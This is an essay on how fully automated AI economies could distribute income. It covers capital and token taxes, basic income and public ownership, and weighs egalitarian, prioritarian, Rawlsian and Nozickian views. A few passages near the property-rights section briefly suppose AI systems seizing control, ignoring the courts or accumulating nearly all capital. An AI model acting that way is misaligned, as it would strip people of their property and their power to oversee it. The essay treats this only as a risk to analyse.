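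Trammell and Patel are less worried about ordinary housing. They think the very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in family homes around Kansas City. Land isn't scarce everywhere. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. City homes cost more mainly because they are close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect that proximity to matter less after full automation. If they are right, poor renters would benefit, but poor homeowners would not.

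This forecast conflicts with Imas's. If rich people spend more of their money on live performances, restaurants and personal attention, they will still want to live near the people who provide these services. Couture and his coauthors found that this kind of demand was already drawing rich Americans into city centers. Trammell and Patel also mention that land could eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Poor households would then be competing for land with businesses that want it for these uses, as well as with rich people.

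### When the scarce good is human time

Human time is also in limited supply, but poor people own some of it. If rich people bid up the price of care, teaching or hospitality, some of the money goes to care workers, teachers and waiters, whereas most of the money from higher land prices goes to landowners.

Imas says that work of this kind already employs nearly 50 million Americans. Households in the richest fifth spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much higher for in-person dining, entertainment and education. If ordinary households come to spend as rich ones do now, demand for this work will grow. Imas claims only that labor's share of income won't fall to zero. He is less hopeful about poor countries that make standardized goods for rich ones, and he told *Fortune* that the outcome depends on how fast the change happens (Lichtenberg 2026,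 *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*).

In a reply to Imas's essay, Trammell objects that technology keeps inventing new things to buy. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, but performers still receive almost none of our spending. What rich people buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once AI has invented new products. The objection is strong for entertainment but weaker for nursing and childcare, where many people may still want a human whatever else is for sale.

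Higher wages in human services would also hurt some poor people. Suppose the price of home care doubles from $30 to $60 an hour. A care worker could earn far more, but a retired woman who needs 300 hours of care a year would have to pay another $9,000 a year. If her pension rises only with average prices, she could lose most of her care even as the lowest wages rise.

A forecast of the lowest incomes should already include the care worker's raise, but it can easily leave out the higher price the retired woman pays.

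### Using the prices that poor households pay

Official price indexes usually weight households by how much they spend. In Scenario C, the richest fifth have 74 percent of all income, so such an index would mostly track the prices of what they buy and would be the wrong one for adjusting the floor. The choice of index already matters in the US, where Albouy and his coauthors find that rising rents have hit poor people disproportionately hard.

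Suppose rents are 60 percent higher in C than in A and everything else is 20 percent cheaper. If rent makes up 20 percent of spending in the national index, the index is 4 percent lower in C, and the poorest fifth's $40,000 appears to be worth about $41,700 at A's prices. But if the poorest fifth spend 40 percent of their money on rent, their cost of living is 12 percent higher, and their $40,000 is worth only about $35,700. If Scenario B had the same prices as C, the poorest fifth's gain over A would shrink from $5,000 to $1,250.

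## Whether the floor would be paid for and would last

If well-being depends only on a person's own income, the case for ranking Scenario A above Scenario B is that the three middle fifths have less in B. A tax of $90,000 on each person in the richest fifth could make up the difference. It would pay for $15,000 to each person in the second fifth, $30,000 to each in the middle fifth and $45,000 to each in the fourth. Incomes in B would then be $35,000, $60,000, $90,000, $135,000 and $910,000. No group would have less than in A, and the poorest and richest would both have more.

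The tax takes only 9 percent of the richest fifth's income, so people have to choose between A and B only if this transfer is unavailable or would destroy much of the growth. The richest fifth have $285,000 each in A, so they would still prefer B after the tax as long as they had more than $375,000 before it. To push their pre-tax incomes below $375,000, the tax would have to slow the growth of those incomes from about 5.7 percent a year to 2.3 percent.

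### Possible and actual compensation

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed judging a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and John Hicks proposed a similar test. The move from A to B passes Kaldor's test easily because, if we count one person from each fifth, the winners gain $720,000 and the losers lose $90,000.

But the test doesn't require anyone to pay. If money can be transferred without loss, the test only compares total incomes, which is the same as setting ε at 0. Amartya Sen pointed out that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, because the change is then a Pareto improvement, and that if they don't, their ability to pay does nothing for the losers.

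The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on how likely the government is to make the transfer. At ε = 2, A's equivalent income is $69,400. B's is $62,800 without the transfer and about $77,100 with it. If we average social welfare over the two possibilities, B ranks above A only if the chance of the transfer is more than about 51 percent.

Past efforts to compensate people for economic change are not encouraging. Dynan and colleagues describe Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program begun in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to international trade. It paid for retraining and, for people over 50 who took a worse-paid job, replaced half of their lost wages for up to two years. Its authorization has lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can join. Places that lost factories to Chinese competition eventually regained jobs, but nearly all of them went to newcomers.

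Compensation might be even harder to win in B, because nobody there is poorer than today. The middle fifths lose only compared with a future that didn't happen, and voters may not see that as a loss.

A government could instead try to prevent the losses by holding back the technology. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation can raise total consumption while low-skilled households with little wealth consume less. A tax high enough to stop automation protects their wages, but in one version of the model it lowers total consumption by 15 percent. Transfers could leave everyone better off than the tax would, if the government could be relied on to make them.

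Money may also be the wrong kind of compensation for some people who lose their jobs. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, and many would accept less. But a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary, and this share was about the same among people with low, middle and high incomes. These workers would still be worse off if their lost wages were replaced in full. Their answers may understate the loss, since Jacobs asked about leaving a job by choice while other people kept theirs.

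### Absolute and relative targets

The tax needed to help people whom AI replaces depends on whether the government wants to protect their old income or their old share of the economy. Jackson and Kanik calculate the tax rate for both goals. Their model predicts that wages will fall for workers who compete with AI and rise for those who build it.

Suppose there are as many replaceable workers as AI builders, both groups contribute equally to producing ordinary goods, and everyone earns $50,000 when firms first adopt AI. Suppose also that only the builders can produce AI. The tax falls on the builders' wages, and all the revenue goes to the replaceable workers. The model's formulas then give the results below.

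| AI productivity, compared with the start | Builders' wage before tax | Replaceable workers' wage | Tax to keep their old income | Tax to keep their old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | $70,700 | $35,400 | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 16 | $200,000 | $12,500 | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| 100 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 9.0% | 49.5% |

The tax rate needed to keep replaceable workers at their old income rises and then falls. Their wages drop quickly at first. Later their wages have little further to fall, while the builders' wages keep growing, so a lower rate covers the shortfall. The rate needed to preserve the replaceable workers' old share of income keeps rising, because the gap between the two groups' wages keeps widening.

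When AI is 16 times as productive as at the start, a government with the absolute target leaves the replaceable workers with $50,000 and the builders with $162,500. With the relative target, both have $106,250. A politician who promises that nobody will be worse off than before AI therefore promises much less than one who promises everyone a constant share, and the difference grows as AI becomes more productive.

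These rates are optimistic because Jackson and Kanik assume that higher taxes on wages don't make people work less. The falling part of the curve also isn't guaranteed, because in some cases where replaceable workers can also help to build AI, the required tax rises until their wages start to recover.

If one company controls AI, the government can also tax its profits, but in the early years those profits are too small to cover the workers' losses. In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, they are large enough only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government has to tax the builders' wages as well. A monopoly also slows the spread of AI and reduces total output, so with the right transfers, all workers would do better if AI companies had to compete.

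The two targets also require very different transfers in the invented scenarios. Giving the middle fifths in B the incomes they would have had in A would take 9 percent of the richest fifth's income. Restoring every group's present share of national income would take about 42 percent and raise the poorest fifth's income to $61,500.

### Taxing capital

If income comes to depend on who owns the machines, as Trammell and Patel expect, most of the money for transfers has to come from capital. They recommend a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, and acknowledge its drawbacks.

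At present, a country that saves less has a smaller economy, but its long-run growth rate depends mainly on new technology. In a fully automated economy, where machines can build more machines, growth depends on how much of their income the machines' owners reinvest. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and the owners reinvest all of it, so the economy grows at the same rate. If the government takes a quarter of that income and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls to 15 percent. After thirty years, the economy is less than a third as large as it would have been without the tax.

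Capital can also leave. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. Factories are hard to move, so the investor puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one, and if it earns 100 percent, it takes no more than a year. Robot factories would also be easier to put in remote places, since they wouldn't need local workers.

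Governments could agree on a common tax, but enforcing it might become harder. Rich countries can put pressure on today's tax havens because the havens have small economies. A haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Some taxes would do less damage. Landowners can't move their land abroad, though land and other natural resources earn too small a share of national income for a tax on them to pay for much. Trammell and Patel also favor taxing large inheritances. About half of the money people leave behind is money they meant to spend before they died, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing living people's capital does. A constant tax on consumption wouldn't discourage saving at all in a simple model of an automated economy, but it would leave ownership of capital as concentrated as before.

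The American tax system is badly prepared for this shift. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, only rich owners of capital gain, and extra growth is twice as large as in the milder ones. Yet after thirty years, federal debt is lower by 49 percentage points of GDP, the same amount as in the milder scenario where the top fifth gains from both capital and labor. The additional growth brings in no more revenue because capital income is taxed at an assumed 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the top fifth's income overall. If the gains in the harshest scenario came from both capital and labor, debt would be 94 points lower.

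The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, thinks that in a future as rich as the one they describe, a very small tax would give everyone a comfortable life if somebody could enforce it. Scenario C supports this, since the poorest fifth's entire income of $40,000 per person is only 4 percent of what a person in the richest fifth receives. But Trammell and Patel want to stop the gap from growing without limit, and a small tax wouldn't do that. Someone who cares only about the floor can accept a much lower tax rate, with less harm to growth, than someone who also cares about the gap.

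### Cash, shares and token taxes

The most familiar floor is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Replacing existing benefits with it would save money but could lower the floor, because more of the money would go to childless working-age adults and middle-income households, and less to people who are poor, old or disabled.

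A basic income can also shrink slowly relative to average income. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out that a fixed payment becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. A payment of $10,000 is an eighth of average income today, but it would be less than 4 percent in Scenario C if it rose only with prices. If it rose with average income, it would reach $34,000. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the payment to capital income and paying for it with capital taxes, but they warn that owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

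They also consider universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital instead of a cash payment. The income grows with the capital stock, so nobody has to vote for each increase. People must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Trammell and Patel also observe that anyone who sold their shares and spent the money would have no wages with which to recover.

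A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. Growiec and colleagues find that it could reduce inequality, possibly more than a capital tax would, but only temporarily. In their model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income shrinks, eventually leaving the token tax with almost nothing to tax. Income goes instead to workers and owners of physical capital if AI still needs human help with some tasks, or almost entirely to the owners of computers and robots if it doesn't.

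This complicates the proposal in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which urges governments to pass such a tax early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. Early revenue could still be useful if the government spent it on shares for the public and didn't come to depend on the tax.

Dynan and colleagues see public ownership as more secure than high tax rates. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but giving away the public's shares would meet more political and legal resistance. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxes, mostly so they can pay shareholders more, and public ownership would make the public one of those shareholders. The government would still have to decide how to pay for the shares and whether to invest in private start-ups, where much of the new wealth is appearing.

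Public ownership of a fund doesn't guarantee the income residents get from it. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, so residents' incomes fell even though the fund survived.

### Political influence without work

A government that could easily afford the floor might stop wanting to pay for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight wars, and need most of them to obey the law without being forced to. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. If AI did the work and the fighting, and taxes on AI paid for the government, these reasons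 would weaken even if elections continued.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Their governments don't depend on a productive population for money, and *Position* predicts that a government living on AI revenue would be similar. But Norway has plenty of oil and a generous welfare state. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in the source of government revenue. Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, though, so it doesn't show what would happen in a country that didn't need them.

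Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. The argument about hard work is weaker than it looks, because they also say that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now, so governments would worry less about discouraging work but more about discouraging saving.

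They also doubt that people who lost their economic role would lose all political power. People can also have power because they are able to cause serious damage, and that ability might remain widespread. A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment under the essay that attacks which endanger people would do less harm to a state run largely by machines. A state that did fear its citizens would also have a reason to control them more tightly. The reply is persuasive on one point, that a floor which depends on threats is not secure.

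Evidence on wealth and political influence is mixed. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed US policy changes with surveys of what people at different incomes wanted. The wishes of affluent people and business groups predicted what the government did, while those of average citizens had almost no separate effect. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 percent of such proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. But "rich" in this research means roughly the top tenth by income, so it is weak evidence about the influence of a few people with enormous AI fortunes.

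Growth alone hasn't made Americans more willing to pay. Dynan and colleagues note that inflation-adjusted median income is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, yet federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades. Congress has expanded health insurance for people with low incomes, but it also passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and large benefit cuts in 2025.

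### Whether property rights would survive

Both taxes and public shares depend on someone enforcing the law. Mowshowitz doubts that today's property rights would survive a transition to machines that outperform people at everything. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all the capital because they would be the best investors. If they couldn't, whoever controlled them might still ignore other people's claims. He adds that a heavy wealth tax is itself a mild failure to respect property rights, so anyone who calls for one can't also assume those rights are untouchable.

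This objection weakens the case for public ownership as a safeguard. Shares may protect the floor from a new majority in Congress, but not from a government or an AI system that no longer obeys the courts. People who had lost all leverage would then depend on charity, which nobody would have to provide even if it cost very little.

Growiec and colleagues set aside the possibility that AI seizes control, so their comparison of policies can't address this objection. They do describe a milder case in which AI systems own a growing share of the economy and people keep the rest. Inequality among people could then fall because the fastest-growing incomes would go to AI systems. An analyst who looked only at the Gini coefficient would miss that people's share of the economy had shrunk.

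### How much risk Scenario C is worth

Suppose Scenario C might collapse. The poorer four-fifths would have $10,000 each, half of what the poorest have today, and the richest fifth would have $1.32 million. Total income would be the same as before. If Scenario A carries no such risk and p is the chance of collapse, C has higher expected social welfare when:

p < (welfare in C − welfare in A) ÷ (welfare in C − welfare after collapse)

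At ε = 1, the average logarithm of income, in thousands of dollars, is 4.89 in C, 4.51 in A and 3.28 after a collapse. C is 0.38 higher than A and 1.61 higher than a collapse, so it is worth the risk if p is below 0.38 ÷ 1.61, or about 24 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | C is worth the risk if collapse is less likely than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
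| 1 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 9% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.6% |

C ranks above A at every value of ε when its incomes are certain, but even a small risk of political collapse can reverse that ranking for someone who is strongly averse to inequality. If the risk is spread evenly over thirty years, C stays above A only while the risk is below about 0.9 percent a year at ε = 1, or about 0.15 percent a year at ε = 2, and nobody can estimate the chance of a collapse with that precision.

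A much smaller risk of collapse would be enough to rank B below A, because B's lead is small. If B could collapse in the same way, with all income above $10,000 going to the richest fifth, it would rank above A at ε = 1 only if the chance of collapse were below about 5 percent.

The slower future, A, may also be risky. If A had a 5 percent chance of collapsing into incomes of $10,000 for the poorer four-fifths and $560,000 for the richest fifth, the acceptable risk in C would rise from 24 to 28 percent at ε = 1, and from about 4 to 9 percent at ε = 2. The comparison depends on how much extra danger the wider gap brings, and arguments about AI and political power often describe dangers that slower growth would only postpone.

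These calculations average social welfare across the possible outcomes. Another method first calculates each person's expected well-being and then applies the social welfare function to those expectations. Utilitarians get the same answer from both, but prioritarians may not. If well-being is the square root of income (η = 0.5) and α is 1, then ε is 1 and the limit for C is 24 percent under the first method and about 35 percent under the second.

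The methods can conflict even when everyone would accept the gamble. If η stays at 0.5, α rises to 3 (making ε equal to 2) and the chance of collapse is 6 percent, all five groups have higher expected well-being in C than in A. Someone who judges prospects therefore prefers C, but someone who judges outcomes prefers A, because a collapse would leave four-fifths of the population very poor, however good their prospects had been.

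## When equality matters apart from income and happiness

Suppose nobody in Scenario C compares their income with other people's, no good gets scarcer, and nothing threatens the floor. Each fifth of the population is then better off in C than in Scenario A. Sakamoto shows that prioritarianism, the sufficiency view and a version of egalitarianism that respects the Pareto principle are approximately special cases of one family of social welfare functions. These views differ only in how strongly they respond to inequality and poverty, and all rank C above A.

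Someone who still prefers A has to reject the Pareto principle or claim that the five incomes leave out something important. Philosophers have defended both positions.

### Equality as a value in itself

Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Parfit (1995) introduced the name in *Equality or Priority?* and tests the belief by imagining a world whose two halves don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. People in one half have a well-being level of 100, and those in the other half have 200. He asks whether it would be better if everyone were at 140. The inequality between the halves can't cause envy or put anyone in another person's power, so someone who answers yes because 140 each is more equal must think that inequality is bad even when it has no effects.

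Parfit also named the best-known argument against this belief, the leveling-down objection. Suppose a disaster turned C into A. Every group would lose income, but the gap between the richest and poorest fifths would shrink from $960,000 to $255,000, so a telic egalitarian has to say that the disaster was good in one way. In Parfit's own, harsher example, a telic egalitarian has to say the same about blinding everyone who can see, although it would do nothing for people who are already blind.

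Telic egalitarians can reply that they value well-being too, and that the losses from the disaster outweigh the gain in equality. Parfit calls them moderates if they say this in every case where more equality would benefit nobody, and strong egalitarians if they think the gain in equality sometimes outweighs the losses. Parfit (2012) later argued that moderates still face the objection, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

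A simple formula shows how strong an egalitarian would have to be to prefer A:

value = average well-being − k × average gap

The average gap is the expected difference in well-being between two randomly chosen people, and k is the weight given to equality. If well-being is the logarithm of income, moving from A to C raises average well-being by 0.382 and the average gap by 0.302, so A ranks higher only if k is above about 1.26. Once k passes 0.625, the formula counts a gain for the richest fifth as bad even if nobody else loses, so some strong egalitarians would still prefer C. At 1.26, it also counts a gain for the second-richest fifth as bad.

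In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the objection's claim that, on his view, a world where everyone is blind is better in one way than a world where only some people are. He still thinks it would be worse overall to blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He thinks the objection seems decisive only because people assume what he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone.

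Temkin's counterexample is an afterlife in which mass murderers end up happier than saints, although the saints are no worse off than if the murderers had got what they deserved. Many people would think this was bad, but the Slogan rules that out because the outcome is worse for no one. The philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice harms the saints, so the outcome is worse for someone. Temkin answers that the saints might not know that the murderers exist. He also describes an afterlife with no saints, where murderers have wonderful lives. If that afterlife is bad, the reason can hardly be that it is bad for the murderers.

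Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, asks why we should care about an ideal if it makes no difference to anyone's life. His question is harder to answer for equality than for punishment, because murderers have done something to deserve worse lives, but people in C don't deserve to lose income just because others have less. Temkin's example gives us a reason to doubt the Slogan, but it doesn't give someone who sees nothing good in the disaster a reason to change their mind.

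### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians avoid the leveling-down objection because they don't value equality in itself, so they see nothing good in a disaster that turns C into A. Parfit compares their view to the effect of altitude on breathing. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, prioritarians think that helping a badly off person matters more because her life is going badly, and that it would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

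Temkin objects that prioritarians can't explain what many egalitarians dislike about a wide gap. If only the richest gain and nobody loses, prioritarians have to approve, however far ahead the richest already are.

He also discusses the philosopher Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians violate the spirit of the Slogan too. Prioritarians think an outcome is better if a benefit goes to someone badly off than if the same benefit goes to someone well off. They therefore agree with Temkin that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much it benefits people. This weakens one reason for preferring their view to his, but prioritarians still never have to welcome a loss that helps nobody.

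### Having enough

In his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. If everyone did, he argued, it wouldn't matter morally whether some people had more than others.

Crisp reached a similar view from the Beverly Hills case, in which someone can give fine wine either to rich people or to people who are even richer. Prioritarians have to give the merely rich some extra weight, but Crisp sees no reason to. He thinks compassion gives us reason to put badly off people first, but only until their lives are good enough. In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), Temkin acknowledges that the case also threatens egalitarianism.

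No fixed line for having enough can favor A. If the line is below $30,000, everyone has enough in both scenarios, and a strict believer in sufficiency has no reason to prefer either. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes the philosopher Paula Casal's objection that Frankfurt hasn't shown that it doesn't matter how people share the rest once everyone has enough. If a government earned a huge sum from AI in a country where nobody was poor, few people would think it acceptable to give all the money to one family.

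A high line has the opposite problem. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) points out that rare diseases and accidents will always leave some people below it. If even a small benefit to them takes priority over any benefit to people above the line, a society has to spend all its spare money on harder and harder cases, and nobody can consume more than the minimum. Giving people below the line strong but limited priority would avoid this, but then an analyst has to decide how much extra weight to give them as well as where to set the line.

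Critics also doubt that any particular level counts as enough, and *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021) tries to answer them. Crisp suggests that about eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone, but that standard is hard to convert into an income.

Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes adding a second line, based on relative fairness, that can move. Whether a moving line favors A depends on what it follows:

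- At half the median income, the line is $45,000 in A and $50,000 in C. The poorest fifth fall $15,000 short in A but only $10,000 short in C, so C does better.
- At half the average income, the line is $60,000 in A and $136,000 in C. Only the poorest fifth fall short in A, but the three poorest fifths do in C, so A does better.

*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who believe in a minimum should also accept an upper limit on riches. A limit of $500,000 would count against C, where the richest fifth have $1 million each. But the natural remedy would be to tax away the excess rather than to choose A, which would leave everyone with less.

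### What Rawls would say about the higher floor

If Rawls cared only about income, he would prefer C. His difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged (*A Theory of Justice*, revised edition, 1999), and the poorest fifth have $10,000 more in C.

However, Rawls puts two other requirements before this one. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, such as the right to vote, and the political liberties must be worth roughly as much to poor people as to rich people. Society must also provide fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talent and motivation have the same chances whatever class they were born into. Rawls doesn't allow a society to trade either requirement for higher incomes.

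Rawls also measures how well off the least advantaged are by what he calls primary goods, which people need whatever their aims in life. These include income and wealth, but also rights, opportunities, positions of responsibility and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of a society that help people believe they have worth. The least advantaged could therefore have more money in C and still be worse off by his measure.

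To decide whether a Rawlsian should reject C, an analyst would need to know:

- whether the richest fifth can buy so much political influence that ordinary votes count for little, even if they leave the floor alone
- whether a gifted child from a poor family is less likely to become a judge or run a company than an equally gifted child from a rich one
- whether schools, employers and officials treat poor people as inferior
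- whether the poorest could have even more under another arrangement that growth would survive

Scenario A has to pass the same tests, and it might fail some of them too, because its richest fifth have 9.5 times as much as its poorest fifth.

People can lose self-respect even if they feel no envy. If someone whose work nobody needs would want more than $10,000 a year to make up for that loss, C doesn't raise the floor by Rawls's measure, even though it raises the lowest income. But Rawls gives no exact rate for converting self-respect into money, so two Rawlsians could agree on all the facts and still disagree about C.

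Stark reports in *Rawlsian Self-Respect* that most writers on the subject think Rawls confuses two ideals. Self-respect could mean, for example, seeing oneself as other people's equal or being confident in one's plans and abilities. Equal rights and fair treatment may be enough for people to see themselves as equals, even in a very unequal society. Their confidence may depend on having useful work, which they could lose to AI in either scenario. A Rawlsian can reply that people need both kinds of self-respect, but evidence about one isn't evidence about the other.

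C could be unjust if another arrangement would do more for the poorest, though that wouldn't make A any better. Suppose the government took $100,000 from each person in the richest fifth, a tenth of their income, and shared it among the three poorest fifths so that everyone in them had the same income, about $103,000. If this tax is feasible and wouldn't destroy the growth, C without it violates the difference principle, and a Rawlsian should choose C with the tax.

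Rawls is less clear about gains that don't reach the poorest. Suppose two people could be equally well off, or one could be better off at no cost to the other. Parfit found three different answers to this choice in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls favors equality in one passage, treats the outcomes as equally good in a diagram, and favors the gain in another passage. Parfit thinks the last is Rawls's real view, because people behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be the ones who gain. If Parfit is right, Rawls would not object to the gap itself even if the floor in C were only $30,000.

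### Living as equals

Relational egalitarians care about how people treat one another more than about what each person has. In her 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a society in which people live as equals. T. M. Scanlon, in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), objects to inequality when it stigmatizes people, gives some of them too much control over others' lives, or makes economic and political institutions unfair.

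Suppose a woman in the richest fifth of C owns most of the housing in a small town and its largest employer. Her tenants have $40,000 each, more than they would have in A, and she has always treated them well. But they are careful never to criticize her, because she could evict or fire them at any time. A relational egalitarian would object to this even if the tenants were cheerful and didn't envy her.

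The same income gap might be harmless if the tenants had secure leases and could easily find other jobs. An analyst therefore can't tell from the incomes in A and C which scenario is better on this view. They would need to know who controls housing, jobs and important AI services, and what legal protection everyone else has.

Arneson (2014) complains that supporters of social equality haven't shown it to be valuable in itself, despite its good reputation. They still need to explain which kinds of social inequality are bad in themselves, and why. The example of the tenants suggests an answer, that it is bad to live at someone else's mercy even if that person never uses her power. But Parfit would call this a bad effect of inequality, as he does servility and the loss of self-respect.

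Relational egalitarians can accept that and still have a strong case. They don't have to say that a loss for everyone is good in some way, because they object to what happens to particular people. But they do have to show that the wider gap in C would lead to more domination or stigma than in A. If a law strengthening tenants' rights could prevent this, the better response is to pass it and keep the higher incomes.

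The tenants might also prefer the extra $10,000 to better protection. That counts in favor of C but may not be decisive. Most countries don't let citizens sell their votes, partly because the sales would leave other people with less say. Tenants who accept a powerful landlord could likewise make it harder for their neighbors to stand up to her.

### How people came by their money

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. He held that people are entitled to what they acquired fairly from nature or received through voluntary exchange or gift, and that society must put right past violations of these rules.

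Nozick's most famous example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who gets rich because each fan chooses to pay 25 cents to see him play. He asks who could complain, since everyone else still has their fair share. Nozick would not object to the gap in C if customers had freely paid the richest fifth for AI services. If AI companies had violated translators' rights by using their work without permission, he would want them to compensate the translators, however small the gap.

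The incomes in the invented scenarios also include taxes and transfers, and Nozick objected to taxing some people to help others. He might therefore think A and C are both unjust, regardless of which has the higher minimum income.

Temkin thinks the Chamberlain example owes much of its force to the Slogan, because the example leads us to conclude that the exchange can't be bad if nobody is worse off. But people who never watched Chamberlain play would have grounds to complain if he used his fortune to buy their homes or influence their elections.

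Parfit challenges this way of thinking by first imagining that food falls from the sky onto some people and not others. The people it landed on could hardly say that this alone made it theirs. He then asks about people who work equally hard on land of different quality, and about people with different natural talents. At each step, it gets harder to say why luck should decide who is rich. Someone who inherits shares in a robot factory and never works seems to be in much the same position as someone who happened to be standing where the food fell.

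Parfit cautions that even if people have no special claim to their advantages, redistributing them requires a further reason, which helps Nozick's side. Prioritarians have such a reason, but it is a reason to tax the richest fifth in C, not to prefer A.

Some egalitarians also care about how a gap arose. Parfit calls people deontic egalitarians if they think inequality is unjust only when someone has acted wrongly. On one version of this view, a government that hands out resources must give everyone the same amount, but it has no duty to even them out if the wind scattered them unequally. A deontic egalitarian could accept C if nobody had brought about the gap. But incomes in C depend heavily on laws about patents, inheritance and tax, so a legislature that knew what those laws would do may resemble the government handing out resources.

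### Adding these views to a ranking

An analyst can treat one of these views as a constraint. They first rule out any scenario that violates it, such as one that denies some people a fair say in politics, and then rank the rest by social welfare. This approach suits Rawls and Nozick, who don't let higher incomes make up for violations of basic liberties or rights.

A constraint ignores degree. A scenario that narrowly fails ranks below one that narrowly passes, even if the lowest incomes in the first are twice as high, and if A and C both fail, the analyst has no scenarios left to rank. Schmidt and Juijn (2021) point out in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* that Nozick didn't decide whether rights could be overridden to prevent a catastrophe.

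Another option is to count a person's standing in society as part of their well-being. The table shows how large a loss of standing, expressed as an equally harmful cut in income, would make each group worse off in C than in A. This assumes that well-being otherwise rises with the logarithm of income.

| | Income in A | Income in C | Worse off in C if the loss of standing is as bad as losing more than |
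|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $30,000 | $40,000 | 25% of income |
| Second fifth | $60,000 | $70,000 | 14% |
| Middle fifth | $90,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | $135,000 | $150,000 | 10% |

If the richest fifth lost no standing, average well-being would be higher in C than in A unless each of the other four groups suffered a loss of standing at least as bad as losing about 38 percent of their income.

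This method works well for relational harms because it lets people weigh them against the higher incomes. But it treats domination as something that enough money can make up for, which Anderson and Scanlon might not accept. It can also count the same harm twice, since surveys about other people's incomes may already pick up some of the shame of low status. It can't include Temkin's view unchanged, because he thinks inequality can be bad without being bad for anyone.

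The last option is to leave the ranking alone and report the other verdicts beside it. Schmidt and Juijn do something similar in what they call a "moral sensitivity analysis". They argue that reducing inequality within rich countries would raise well-being over time, then check whether people with other moral views should agree. They find that most should, though they are less sure about followers of Nozick. Their conclusion doesn't carry over to A and C, because they assume that other things are equal, and here the more equal scenario leaves every group with less money. But an analyst could use the same method:

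| View | A or C? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Telic egalitarianism | C, unless equality has a very large weight | The weight given to equality |
| Prioritarianism | C | Nothing, if everyone is better off in C |
| Sufficiency with a fixed line | C, or neither if everyone has enough in both | A line that rises with average income |
| Rawls | C on income alone | Unequal liberties, opportunities or self-respect, or a feasible tax that would raise the floor |
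| Relational equality | Incomes can't settle it | Who has power over whom, and what the law lets them do |
| Nozick | Incomes can't settle it | How people acquired their wealth |

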